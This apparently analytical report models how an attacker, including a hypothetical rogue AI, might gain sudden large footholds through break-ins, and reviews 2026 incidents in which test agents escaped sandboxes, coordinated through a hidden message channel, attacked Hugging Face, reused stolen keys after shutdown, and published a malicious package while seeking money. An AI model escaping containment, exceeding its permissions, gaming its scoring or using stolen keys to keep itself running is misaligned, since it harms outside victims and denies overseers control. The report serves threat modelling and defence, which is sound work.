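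If attackers always gained the same fraction of victims' losses, such as 10%, gains and losses would have the same tail exponent, a. If gains instead grow as losses to a power p below 1, the fraction shrinks as losses get bigger, and the exponent for gains is a/p. With a = 0.7 and p = 0.5, the exponent for gains is 1.4. Very large gains would then be much rarer than with a fixed fraction, and the average gain would be finite.

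The exponent for costs depends heavily on how fast the cost of a data breach grows with the number of stolen records. Wheatley and colleagues cite two earlier estimates. In one, cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76. In the other, which included larger breaches, the power is 0.3. Wheatley and colleagues' exponent of 0.35 for stolen records would become about 0.46 for costs under the first estimate and about 1.2 under the second. Both estimates concern victims' costs, and attackers' gains might follow a different pattern. The exchange thefts suggest that p is below 1 for money a thief can spend, but none of these studies measured it.

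None of the exponents above describes chains of break-ins like the one that led from Trivy to LiteLLM, because each study counts a chain either as one event or as several unrelated ones.

### The missing count of attempts

The studies count successful break-ins, but an attacker deciding whether to try cares more about how many attempts a success takes. Blockaid's 212 incidents would imply very different success rates depending on the number of attempts, as these invented totals show.

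| Attempts in six months | Share that succeeded | Chance of being one of the four largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21% | 1 in 250 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10 million | 0.002% | 1 in 2.5 million |

If an attempt costs $50,000, the first row implies an average cost of about $12.5 million per very large theft, well below the average haul of $177 million. The second row implies a cost of $1.25 billion, far more than the theft would bring in. None of the datasets above includes failed attempts, so they can't support even a rough range for the chance that an attempt leads to a very large theft.

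*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 flaws that security firms found in blockchain software with 218 real thefts, worth about $7.76 billion, between January 2022 and March 2026. That is about one theft for every 109 flaws, but the ratio isn't a success rate for attacks. The flaws are ones that auditors reported, usually so that someone could fix them, not ones that attackers tried to use. A thief may also use a weakness that no auditor looked at, such as a stolen key.

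A count of attempts would also need to define what counts as an attempt. An automated program can probe thousands of sites in an hour, while the Drift thieves spent six months on a single target. An average that combined the two would be misleading for both, so a useful figure would give the chance of success for a particular kind of attempt and amount of effort.

The number of attempts matters even more if AI reduces the effort each one takes. With an exponent of 0.74, ten times as many successful thefts would typically make the largest one about 22 times as large, until the thieves ran out of big enough targets. This assumes the extra thefts come from the same distribution as the old ones, but they may not, because low-effort attempts might mostly succeed against small, badly defended targets. Blockaid's count of incidents rose sharply in early 2026 while total losses fell, which fits that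 possibility, though the Bybit theft distorts the comparison.

Break-ins that nobody discovers or reports are missing too. Wheatley and colleagues cite estimates that companies take roughly 200 days on average to discover a breach. Among breaches that entered one public database in the second half of 2012, half had happened more than 49 days earlier and a tenth more than 570 days earlier. The 2016 study had no size for almost 40% of its events, and if many of those were large, its estimates are too optimistic. Cryptocurrency thefts are less of a problem, because the owner usually notices that the money is gone. Espionage and quiet takeovers of software projects leave much less evidence, and we cannot tell from the single XZ Utils near miss how many similar attempts succeeded.

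Near misses are the easiest of the missing data to collect. Wheatley and colleagues compare computer security with nuclear power, where operators have to report lesser incidents as well as accidents, rated on a simple international scale. They suggest a similar system for cyber incidents and think companies would report consistently only if the law required it. Such a system would show how often attackers come close to a very large gain before being stopped, though it would still miss attempts that defenders never noticed.

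## Growth models with jumps added

Nobody has counted the attempts that fail, so any model of how often an attacker makes a very large gain has to assume a success rate. Such a model can still show what different rates would imply, and whether adding jumps changes the conclusions of a model with only a growth rate g and a removal rate d. The probabilities in this section are illustrations based on assumed rates, not forecasts.

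Allowing for jumps takes one more term in the simple model:

foothold next month = foothold this month × (1 + g) × (1 − d) + gains from break-ins

Here g covers only steady income, such as payment for work. Three new numbers describe the break-ins and the response to them:

- L is the average number of successful break-ins per month.
- p is the chance that a successful break-in yields more than a chosen threshold.
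- q is the *elimination rate*, the chance per month that defenders find and remove the whole foothold. The removal rate d takes away only a share, so under d alone the foothold never quite reaches zero.

### The chance of a jump

Suppose that break-ins succeed independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Those above the threshold then happen Lp times a month on average. To find the chance of at least one in t months, divide the period into n short intervals. The chance of no jump in any one interval is about 1 − Lpt/n, so the chance of none at all is (1 − Lpt/n)^n, which gets closer to exp(−Lpt) as n grows. Therefore

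chance of at least one jump in t months = 1 − exp(−Lpt)

If the threshold is M times the smallest break-in worth counting, a power law with tail exponent a gives p = M^(−a). With M = 1,000 and the exponent of 0.74 from insurance claims, p is about 0.006, or one success in 166. The table assumes that the foothold survives throughout and that the attacker has one success a month for 72 months, which is how long the attacker's share took to grow 1,000-fold at 10% a month.

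| Tail exponent | Chance that a success exceeds the threshold | Chance of at least one jump in 72 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.3% | 99% |
| 0.74 | 0.6% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| 1.48 | 0.004% | 0.3% |
| 2.0 | 0.0001% | 0.007% |

The exponent matters more than anything else in the model, and its value of 0.74 comes from counts of victims, not attackers' gains. If gains grow only as the square root of losses, the exponent doubles to 1.48, and the 35% falls to about 0.3%.

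One success a month is also a generous assumption. Blockaid counted an average of about 35 cryptocurrency attacks a month worldwide in the first half of 2026, so this attacker alone would account for almost 3% of them. If the attacker instead succeeds once every ten months, the chance over 72 months falls from 35% to about 4%.

Even with one success a month, the average wait for a jump is 166 months, and the chance of having had one does not reach 50% until month 115. An attacker that could gain 10% a month on everyone else would usually reach 1,000 times its starting share through steady growth before a jump happened.

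That changes if a larger foothold produces more break-ins, for instance because more copies of an AI can work at once. Suppose the attacker starts with one success a month, and both that number and the foothold grow by 10% a month. The chance of a jump then reaches 50% after 26 months, when steady growth alone would have enlarged the foothold only twelvefold. If the foothold and the number of successes both fall by 12.5% a month instead, the attacker can expect only about 7.5 more successes, and its chance of ever making the jump is 4.4%.

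### Racing the defenders

A hunted attacker may not last 72 months. In any short interval, the chance of a jump is proportional to Lp and the chance of elimination is proportional to q. Whichever happens first, the chance that it is the jump is therefore

Lp / (Lp + q)

At an elimination rate of 10% a month, a foothold lasts ten months on average and has a 5.7% chance of making the jump in that time. With ten independent footholds, the chance that at least one makes the jump is 1 − (1 − 0.057)^10, or 44%.

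| Elimination rate per month | Average life of a foothold | One foothold makes the jump | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 months | 38% | 99% |
| 5% | 20 months | 11% | 68% |
| 10% | 10 months | 5.7% | 44% |
| 50% | 2 months | 1.2% | 11% |

Under these conditions, with an elimination rate of 10% a month, a foothold that grows steadily has a 0.07% chance of surviving for 72 months. A jump has a 5.7% chance, which is still low but makes it roughly 75 times as likely a route to a thousandfold gain. If gains really are this heavy-tailed, defenders who prevent slow growth may have dealt with only the smaller part of the risk.

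### One large gain or many small ones

The formulas so far cover only the case where a single gain exceeds the threshold. An attacker could also reach it through several smaller gains, but this is rare when gains are heavy-tailed. When two thefts drawn from the power law with exponent 0.74 total more than 1,000 times the minimum theft size, one of them exceeds that amount by itself in about 99% of cases.

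Large values become rare much faster in an exponential distribution than in a heavy-tailed one, so when two amounts have a large total, usually both are fairly large. If two amounts from an exponential distribution total more than ten times the average, one alone exceeds ten times the average in only 18% of cases. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) contrasts distributions in which a single amount dominates the total with those in which both contribute equally.

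Mathematicians call the heavy-tailed pattern the *principle of a single big jump*. Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005) state it in *The principle of a single big jump* for a fixed number of independent amounts drawn from the same distribution. As a threshold rises, the chance that the total exceeds it becomes equal to the chance that the largest amount exceeds it. The distribution has to be *subexponential*, a class that includes power laws and the lognormal.

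The principle therefore holds whether the power law or the lognormal fits the insurance claims better, but it isn't guaranteed for the tapered power law that Henderson and colleagues also tried.

The single-big-jump principle describes very high thresholds, and 1,000 may not be high enough. With 72 successes, the largest gain exceeds 1,000 35% of the time, but the total exceeds it about 64% of the time if the attacker keeps everything, because several gains of a few hundred can be enough. At a threshold of 100,000, the two probabilities are about 1.4% and 1.5%. So a very large foothold most likely came from one event, while a moderately large one could have come from three or four.

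A version of the principle also holds when the number of successes is random. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) proves that the chance of a very large total is then approximately the average number of successes times the chance that a single gain exceeds the threshold. An attacker with one success a month and a 10% monthly elimination rate averages ten successes, which gives 10 × 0.006, or 6%, compared with 5.7% from the race formula. The proof requires the number of successes to be independent of their sizes, which would not hold if a large theft made elimination more likely.

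The principle also limits what a defender can learn from an attacker's record. Two attackers with the same ten small gains look identical, and whether one of them later becomes large depends mostly on a gain that neither has made yet. Estimating g more accurately from those ten gains wouldn't help predict that gain.

### Large footholds that shrink on average

An attacker that grows 25% a month and loses 30% keeps 87.5% of its foothold each month, so without jumps the foothold shrinks. If the attacker also makes one break-in a month, a jump can leave the foothold large for some time.

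A gain from k months ago has shrunk to 0.875^k of its original size. It still exceeds the threshold only if it was originally more than 1/0.875^k times the threshold, which has probability p × 0.875^(0.74k). Adding these probabilities over all past months gives p/(1 − 0.875^0.74), which is about 10.6 × 0.006. The foothold therefore exceeds 1,000 times the smallest break-in in at least 6% of months, even though steady income never keeps up with removals. In most months, the foothold would be small and appear to be under control.

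This calculation is a simple case of the Grincevičius–Grey theorem, which *Branching Processes with Immigration in a Random Environment* (2024) sets out. Under the theorem, a process that shrinks on average but receives heavy-tailed additions has the same long-run tail exponent as the additions. Faster removal makes large footholds rarer and shorter-lived, but the exponent stays at 0.74. If defenders doubled the monthly shrinkage to 25%, the 6% would fall to about 3%.

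Large footholds can arise without any large prizes if the monthly growth factor varies enough. Suppose the factor is 2 in a quarter of months and 0.5 in the rest. Its average is 0.875, the same as before. By a standard result, the long-run tail exponent is the positive number b for which the average of the factor raised to the power b equals 1. Here, 0.25 × 2^b + 0.75 × 2^(−b) = 1, so b is about 1.6. *Tails of bivariate stochastic recurrence equation with triangular matrices* (2021) distinguishes this case, where the factor determines the tail, from the case where the added prizes do. If the prizes had a tail exponent of 0.74, they would dominate, because the smaller exponent determines the tail.

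These results assume that defenders remove a share of whatever the attacker has. If they could remove only a fixed amount each month, heavy-tailed gains would be harder to contain. For exponents above 1, the average gain is finite, and removing more than that average would stop the foothold from growing indefinitely. Foss and colleagues explain that such a process can still become very large through a single jump. It declines at its average rate until one month's gain is large enough to make up for all earlier losses and still reach the threshold. For an exponent of 0.74 and no upper limit, no fixed amount is enough, because total gains would grow roughly as time to the power 1.35, while total removals would grow only in proportion to time.

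### Epidemics with superspreaders

Epidemiologists also found that averages can hide a small number of very large events. The *reproduction number* is the average number of people that one case infects, but in a *superspreading* event one case infects far more. In 2005 Lloyd-Smith and colleagues showed how much this unevenness affects the fate of an outbreak.

Take two diseases, each with a reproduction number of 1.5. With the first, infections are spread as evenly as chance allows, and 22% of cases infect nobody. With the other, infections are very uneven, with a *dispersion* of 0.1 (a smaller number means more variation), and 76% of cases infect nobody. An outbreak that starts with one case dies out only if all the chains of infection from that case die out, so the chance of dying out, s, appears on both sides of an equation:

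- even spread: s = exp(−1.5 × (1 − s)), which gives s ≈ 0.42
- uneven spread: s = (1 + 15 × (1 − s))^(−0.1), which gives s ≈ 0.93

So 58% of the even outbreaks take off, compared with about 7% of the uneven ones. But both diseases produce the same number of cases on average, so the uneven outbreaks that survive must eventually be nearly nine times as large, on average, as the surviving even ones. Ten separate introductions of the uneven disease have about a 50% chance of producing at least one outbreak that takes off. The models are different, so it is a coincidence that this is close to the 44% for ten attackers with a 10% elimination rate.

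A dispersion of 0.1 is realistic. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated about that value early in the pandemic, with a range of 0.05 to 0.2 for a reproduction number of 2.5. About 10% of cases may have caused 80% of the infections. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* reports that large outbreaks can happen even when the reproduction number is below 1, although they eventually die out.

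For a chain of break-ins, the equivalent of the reproduction number is the average number of further suppliers that each compromise leads to. Most stolen credentials probably lead nowhere and a few open a widely used package, so a model in which this number varies widely between compromises seems to fit better. If so, most chains would end quickly whatever the average is, and a series of failed worms would be weak evidence that the next one will fail.

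The distribution behind the 93% has an exponential tail, so it is uneven but not heavy-tailed, and one case infecting 1,000 people would be practically impossible under it. Wong and Collins (2020), in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, argued that real superspreading is more extreme, but their evidence was thin. *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions* points out that they had combined 15 events from the original SARS virus with 45 from the virus that causes COVID-19, and that the two largest both came from SARS.

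Outbreaks can also slow down once the superspreaders have had the disease. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* explains that this happens when the people most likely to infect others are also the most likely to catch it, as with very sociable people. It needn't happen when some people are more infectious for biological reasons. Widely used software packages look more like the sociable people, because they often have many contributors and components of their own, which give attackers more ways in. If so, a worm would tend to reach them early, and their owners would clean them up early too. An obscure package used inside something important would be more like the biological case, and could remain a danger for longer.

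### A cap on the largest prize

The thousandfold jump is possible only if some break-in can yield that much. Suppose no break-in can yield more than 100 times the smallest one, because richer victims are too well defended or the attacker can't sell more. The average gain is then finite, at about 9.9 times the smallest. An attacker with one success a month and a foothold that otherwise shrinks by 12.5% a month would have an average foothold of about 79 times the smallest break-in. Even if every success yielded the maximum, the foothold could never exceed 100/0.125, or 800 times the smallest break-in. It therefore can't reach a threshold of 1,000, and comparing rates again gives the right answer.

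A gradual limit helps less. If the chances taper off exponentially around the threshold itself, the 35% falls to about 5%.

Whether a cap is low enough depends on how much the attacker starts with. The $1.5 billion Bybit theft would be 30,000 times the starting money of a thief with $50,000, so the size of the largest known prizes would not prevent a thousandfold gain. Limits on converting stolen funds into usable money may matter more. The alleged KyberSwap thief's wallets had laundered almost $25 million by 2026, which is almost 500 times the $50,000 guessed earlier as his starting money. A cap at that level would rule out a thousandfold jump for him, but not a hundredfold one.

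*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) describes a similar limit in physics. A randomly moving particle can't travel further than its maximum speed allows, which cuts off the far tail of the distribution of distances. An attacker that can launder only a limited amount per day faces a similar cap, which rises the longer the money stays beyond defenders' reach.

### Whether prizes depend on the attacker's size

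So far, the size of a prize has not depended on the attacker. A thousandfold gain therefore gets harder as the foothold grows, because it takes a bigger prize. The table still uses an exponent of 0.74 and one success a month, and sets the smallest break-in counted at $10,000.

| Foothold | Prize needed to multiply it by 1,000 | Chance in 72 months |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10 million | 35% |
| $100,000 | $100 million | 7.6% |
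| $1 million | $1 billion | 1.4% |
| $10 million | $10 billion | 0.3% |

The 35% chance applies only to the smallest attacker. For a thousandfold gain, the attacker with 150 H100 chips would need a prize of about $2.6 billion, which is enough to rent 1% of the world's computing power for a year and larger than any cryptocurrency theft on record. The same calculation puts the chance of a prize that size at about 0.7%. When prizes don't depend on the attacker's size, jumps mostly determine which small attackers become medium-sized. After that, comparing g and d becomes more useful.

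Alternatively, larger attackers may gain proportionally more from a break-in because they can try harder targets. A thousandfold jump is then equally likely whatever the attacker's size, which sounds worse for defenders. But it also makes a long-run growth rate meaningful again, because monthly changes in the logarithm of the foothold add up, and the logarithms of power-law gains aren't heavy-tailed.

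Suppose each month's break-in adds at least 1% to the foothold, and gains above that follow a power law with an exponent of 0.74. In a typical month the foothold grows by about 2.6%. The long-run rate, found by averaging the logarithms of monthly growth, is much higher, at about 12% a month, because roughly one month in 30 at least doubles the foothold. Defenders would have to remove more than 10.8% of the foothold a month to shrink it in the long run. A defender who planned for typical months would remove about 2.5% and fail to contain it, because they had used the wrong value of g in a suitable model.

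The proportional version probably can't hold for long, because it would require ever larger victims. While it holds, large footholds remain possible even when containment succeeds. *Iterated random functions and regularly varying tails* (2017) studies processes with a heavy-tailed growth factor and finds that, when they shrink strongly enough, their long-run size has a tail like the factor's.

### Break-ins that are not independent

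The 44% figure for ten footholds assumes that defenders find and remove each one separately. Footholds run by copies of the same AI may have the same habits or use the same accounts, so discovering one could expose the others.

| How defenders remove the ten footholds | Chance of at least one jump |
|---|---|
| Each separately, at 10% a month | 44% |
| All at once, at 10% a month in total | 38% |
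| All at once, as soon as they find any one | 5.7% |

In the last row, ten footholds do no better than one. They produce ten times as many successes but also give defenders ten times as many chances to find them, so the ratio of Lp to q stays the same. The warning signs that the SolarWinds victims treated as local problems belong in the top row. Connecting them earlier would have moved the case towards the last row.

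Large gains may also come in clusters, for example when one stolen credential opens five rich targets. If the average number of jumps stays the same but they arrive five at a time, the chance of at least one in 72 months falls from 35% to 8%, but an attacker that gets any gets at least five. As with superspreading, clustering makes success rarer and more extreme, so a model based on steady rates is still unsuitable.

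Foss and Richards studied when the single-big-jump principle still holds for dependent amounts. It holds in one of their examples where the tail exponent is unknown but lies between 1 and 2 and is the same for every amount. It fails if all the amounts are identical, since a large total then consists of equal parts. In another example, all the amounts share an unknown parameter that can make very large values much more common. The total still usually exceeds the threshold because one amount does, but when that happens, a second amount exceeds it too about 22% of the time, whereas the chance would be close to zero for independent amounts. (The published formula has the fraction upside down, which would make the probability greater than 1.)

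A newly discovered flaw in widely used software could be a shared parameter of this kind for attackers. Until it was patched, several attackers might make unusually large gains in the same week, and a defender who had planned for one jump at a time would have too few people to respond.

Defenders' reactions also create dependence. Henderson and colleagues cite a comparison of 61 COVID-19 models in which the simplest explanation for the bad forecasts was that those models ignored how people change their behaviour as a threat grows. An attacker model with a fixed q has the same flaw. If a large theft raised the elimination rate from 10% to 50% a month, the thief would have an average of two months to use the money instead of ten. That would make a second jump much less likely, but it couldn't prevent the first, which happens before anyone has a reason to react.

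### Gains that defenders take back

If defenders completely reverse a fraction r of jumps, lasting jumps occur at a rate of Lp(1 − r). Reversing 90% of jumps lowers the chance of a lasting one in 72 months from 35% to 4.2%. To lower it to 1%, defenders would have to reverse almost 98%.

With an exponent of 0.74, taking back 90% of every jump is less effective than preventing 90% of jumps. The attacker needs a prize ten times larger to keep the same amount, but such prizes are only 5.5 times rarer, so the chance falls to 7.6% instead of 4.2%. With an exponent of 2, they would be 100 times rarer, and taking back part of every gain would be the better strategy. Freezing part of a stolen sum, as Arbitrum's council did after the KelpDAO theft, is therefore least effective where the tail is heaviest.

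Speed matters as much as the share. The race formula also applies here if both sides' times vary randomly as it assumes. When defenders need two days on average to reverse a jump and the attacker needs ten to make it permanent, the attacker wins one time in six, and the 35% chance falls to 7%. If the times are swapped, the attacker wins five times in six, and the chance falls only to 30%. Stolen access to thousands of networks may resemble the first case, and cryptocurrency that a thief can move within hours may resemble the second.

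Reversal has a much stronger effect on chains. If each compromise leads to 1.5 others on average, reversing more than a third of them before they lead further brings the average below 1, and every chain eventually dies out. A defence that reversed 40% of compromises would stop a worm from spreading indefinitely, but an attacker who needed one large theft would still have a 23% chance of success, down from 35%.

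## What AI agents have gained from break-ins so far

The AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 left a much fuller record than the SolarWinds attackers or the Bybit thieves. The best-documented break-ins happened during tests at the companies that built the agents. Those companies had logs of what the agents did and often of the reasoning they wrote down.

### Five days in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and found a place to leave each other messages, then a route onto the internet.

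Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted roughly 1,200 agents in contact with each other and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test would score them.

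Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 44% of them took place on Saturday 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is only about 25 actions in total for each of the 700 agents, so either most agents contributed little beyond messages and research, or the recovered log is far from complete.

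OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one machine. They had started with the credentials of 14 users, which were in a public dataset. Once they could run code on one server, they needed less than 13 hours to get administrator-level access in several *clusters*, groups of machines that work together, although some of that access was read-only.

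This was a jump in the number of systems the agents could reach, but it may not have been a jump in computing power, because they were already running on OpenAI's machines. Running 700 copies of a leading model probably takes far more computing power than 41 dataset servers have, and a rogue AI would have to find that computing power itself. The attacker with 150 chips could run only 150 agents at once if each needed its own H100, or 1,500 if ten could share a chip.

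### What they took and what they left alone

The agents copied four private code repositories and some private test data, including a 731-megabyte file. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, databases and messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests.

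Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the attackers had altered any public model, dataset or hosted application, and the company's checks of the software it publishes found nothing wrong. This matters more than the stolen files because developers worldwide download models and software from Hugging Face, so a tainted release could have turned one break-in into a supply-chain compromise. On 13 July an agent did change a private code repository and propose the change for adoption, but the change never got into a release.

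Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones, connected several signals. The company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It closed the flaws the attackers had used, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Some AI companies' models refused to help analyse the attack because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used an open model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it said such work would usually take days.

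MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agent rebuilding its access each time defenders closed one route. But many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. A removal rate estimated from this case could therefore credit Hugging Face with some removals that were really the end of a test.

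OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June its monitoring picked up agents probing its research network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the system they used for messages. It took that system offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by just after midnight that night.

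OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after it ended. While investigating a new alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI blocked the test, shut down the research model's workloads by 23 July and stopped all use of the model on 25 July, but still had to shut down one more version on 29 July. If a developer can overlook a version of a model on its own machines for several days, outsiders would presumably find it harder to count copies on other people's machines.

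### A package with no users

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests. It reported break-ins at three organisations in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth incident. Each time, Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the library through which the tainted LiteLLM had spread. It settled on the plan after about 70 actions and needed more than 1,300 others to carry it out. It spent most of that effort opening an account, because PyPI required an email address and the email services it tried wanted a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a number, but got no money. It eventually found a free email service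 that PyPI had not blocked.

The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of those systems leaked a credential, which the model used to get into the company's live database. The run timed out while the model was preparing another package.

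Claude's package gave the model a small gain in reach and no resources it could keep. The cPGuard attacker reached about 2,950 servers in a similar amount of time because cPGuard already had customers who installed its updates automatically, whereas nobody depended on Claude's package.

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusions. These were modest and may be easier to miss than 17,600 actions in under five days, but they suggest that break-ins by AI agents can also go uncounted.

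The logs partly fill in the missing count of attempts. An unreleased Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them included break-ins. That ratio, about one in 23,500, isn't a success rate, because most runs may never have had a working connection or any reason to use one. The search also left out the runs that contained the fourth incident.

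In simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Because the attacks were simulated, the models gained no real access or resources. The institute had also seen Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test that deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

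### Money, computing power and copies

None of the published accounts describes an agent that still had money, computing power or a running copy of itself after the developers stepped in.

| Incident | Money | Computing power | Running copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | None reported | Temporary use of 41 servers and a cloud customer's rented machine | None reported |
| OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | None reported | Administrator access to a cluster for a few hours | None reported |
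| Claude Mythos 5's package | Tried and failed to get some | Its code ran on 15 scanning systems | None, according to Anthropic |

These accounts come mostly from the developers, and both companies would prefer that the agents had gained nothing. Wijk and colleagues examined how the agents behaved but did not try to confirm OpenAI's account of the damage.

The incident on 19 July came closest to a gain in computing power. Agents in new test runs got administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's cloud machines, which might have let them run their own programs there. They also read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37, and the agents made their largest gains in between.

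Some of those agents found a key that earlier agents, from a different model, had stolen and left in shared storage. They used it to regain administrator access, even though the earlier runs had ended. The formula in the last section assumes that defenders find and remove a whole foothold at once, which is too optimistic in cases like this. A defender who stopped every running agent would also have to find whatever those agents had left behind.

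### Stolen keys as computing power

A stolen database helps an AI keep running only if it leads to computing power, either directly or through money to rent chips. To run on someone else's chips, an AI also needs its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights of large published models often take up hundreds of gigabytes, hundreds of times the size of the 731-megabyte file that agents copied from Hugging Face. Copying that much data is possible, but it takes longer and gives defenders more to notice.

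A stolen key to an AI provider gets around both problems, because the provider already has the chips and the weights and the key holder only sends requests. If the rogue AI is a copy of a model that the provider sells, a working key would let it keep running on the provider's machines, and the key's owner would be billed.

Unit 42 found that criminals already resell this kind of access and that some victims' bills reached millions of dollars before anyone noticed. Its parent company sells protection against such thefts, so it has a reason to publicise the worst cases. Those bills are weak evidence about the typical stolen key, which may have a spending limit or an owner who checks the account.

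A criminal who resells access presumably has to offer a discount, and so earns less than the victim is billed. An AI that used the key instead of reselling access would get everything the victim was billed for. The victim's loss is therefore a better guide to the attacker's gain here than in the cryptocurrency thefts, where the thief loses a large share to launderers and frozen accounts.

Running up a $1 million bill on someone else's account would be a twentyfold gain for an attacker with $50,000. For the attacker with 150 H100s, $1 million would cover less than five months of running costs at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Even that overstates the gain, since AI providers charge more than the bare cost of the chips. A single key of this kind could make a very small AI attacker much larger, but a bigger one would need many keys or a steady supply of new ones to grow as much.

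Break-ins have already yielded many stolen keys. The Shai-Hulud worm's haul included working keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the agents at Hugging Face collected dozens of keys to outside services, though OpenAI does not report that they used any to run a model. A model's provider can see every request made with a stolen key and can cancel the key. It can also apply the safeguards it uses for paying customers, which an AI running on its own chips would avoid. To keep its computing power, an AI that depends on stolen keys would have to replace them as fast as their owners and the providers cancel them.

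### Disclosures since October

More incidents have come to light since the summer. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, summarising a Fortune article of 16 October, reports more than 100 across the leading AI companies, counting cases in which agents left the environments meant to contain them and attacked outside organisations.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents to the public but more than 80 to investigators. No court has tested the claim, and the larger number includes cases in which no attack succeeded. In one incident on 20 September, an agent got out of a training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The state says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

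IBTimes UK's account of the lawsuit mentions no agent that kept money or continued running elsewhere. But if the state's numbers are right, the public had heard of at most about a third of one company's incidents. Developers may be more likely to disclose serious cases, particularly when an outside victim has already noticed, but they may also have more to lose by doing so.

### Agents that wanted a passing score

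The agents in these incidents were trying to pass a test, and most needed only helpful information from the outside world. So the fact that they didn't steal money or chips is weak evidence that they couldn't have. Claude Mythos 5's search for money is a little more informative, because it had a use for a small sum and failed to get it. But that was one run, and it looked only briefly.

The tests also ran without the usual safeguards, so that the companies could see what the models were capable of. OpenAI later repeated part of its test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, and found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Both companies were assessing their own products, but some improvement is plausible, and the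 incidents probably overstate how often the models customers use would do the same.

That is less reassuring about the models customers can't use. Before release, developers run their newest and most capable models internally, including in tests like these with the safeguards off. An AI that escaped from such a test would be running without the customer safeguards.

Whether the agents understood that their targets were real is also in dispute. In July Anthropic said Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise, but it has since withdrawn that explanation as too strong. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with added signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention that they might be, but was about as likely to go ahead. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the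 package by its original route. Another Anthropic model stopped when it realised it had broken into a real company, but it carried on in most of the replays.

The scoring may have made the OpenAI agents bolder. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent caught cheating got the same failing mark as one that admitted it couldn't solve the problem. An agent with an impossible exercise therefore had nothing to lose by attacking Hugging Face. An AI trying to survive on stolen resources would lose its access if caught, so it might attack less often, more quietly, and only where it could use what it gained. The July incidents are better evidence of how quickly agents can gain access than of how much such an AI would keep.

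## Whether a larger defender can absorb sudden losses

An AI that wanted to keep what it stole would face a defending majority with far more people, money and computing power. If its share of the world's AI computing power jumped from 0.001% to 1%, everyone else's share would fall from 99.999% to 99%. The majority would then have 99 times as much computing power as the AI, down from 99,999 times, which is still a large lead. How well that lead protects the majority depends on whether the AI can survive at its new size and whether it can keep gaining. METR's work on rogue replication is about survival, and an argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano is about whether a majority can keep its share.

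### How a rogue AI might support itself

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a METR paper, defines autonomous replication as an AI earning money and using it to get computing power and make new copies of itself, much as *The AI Risk Spectrum* does. The definition does not require the AI to steal its own weights, since someone else might leak them.

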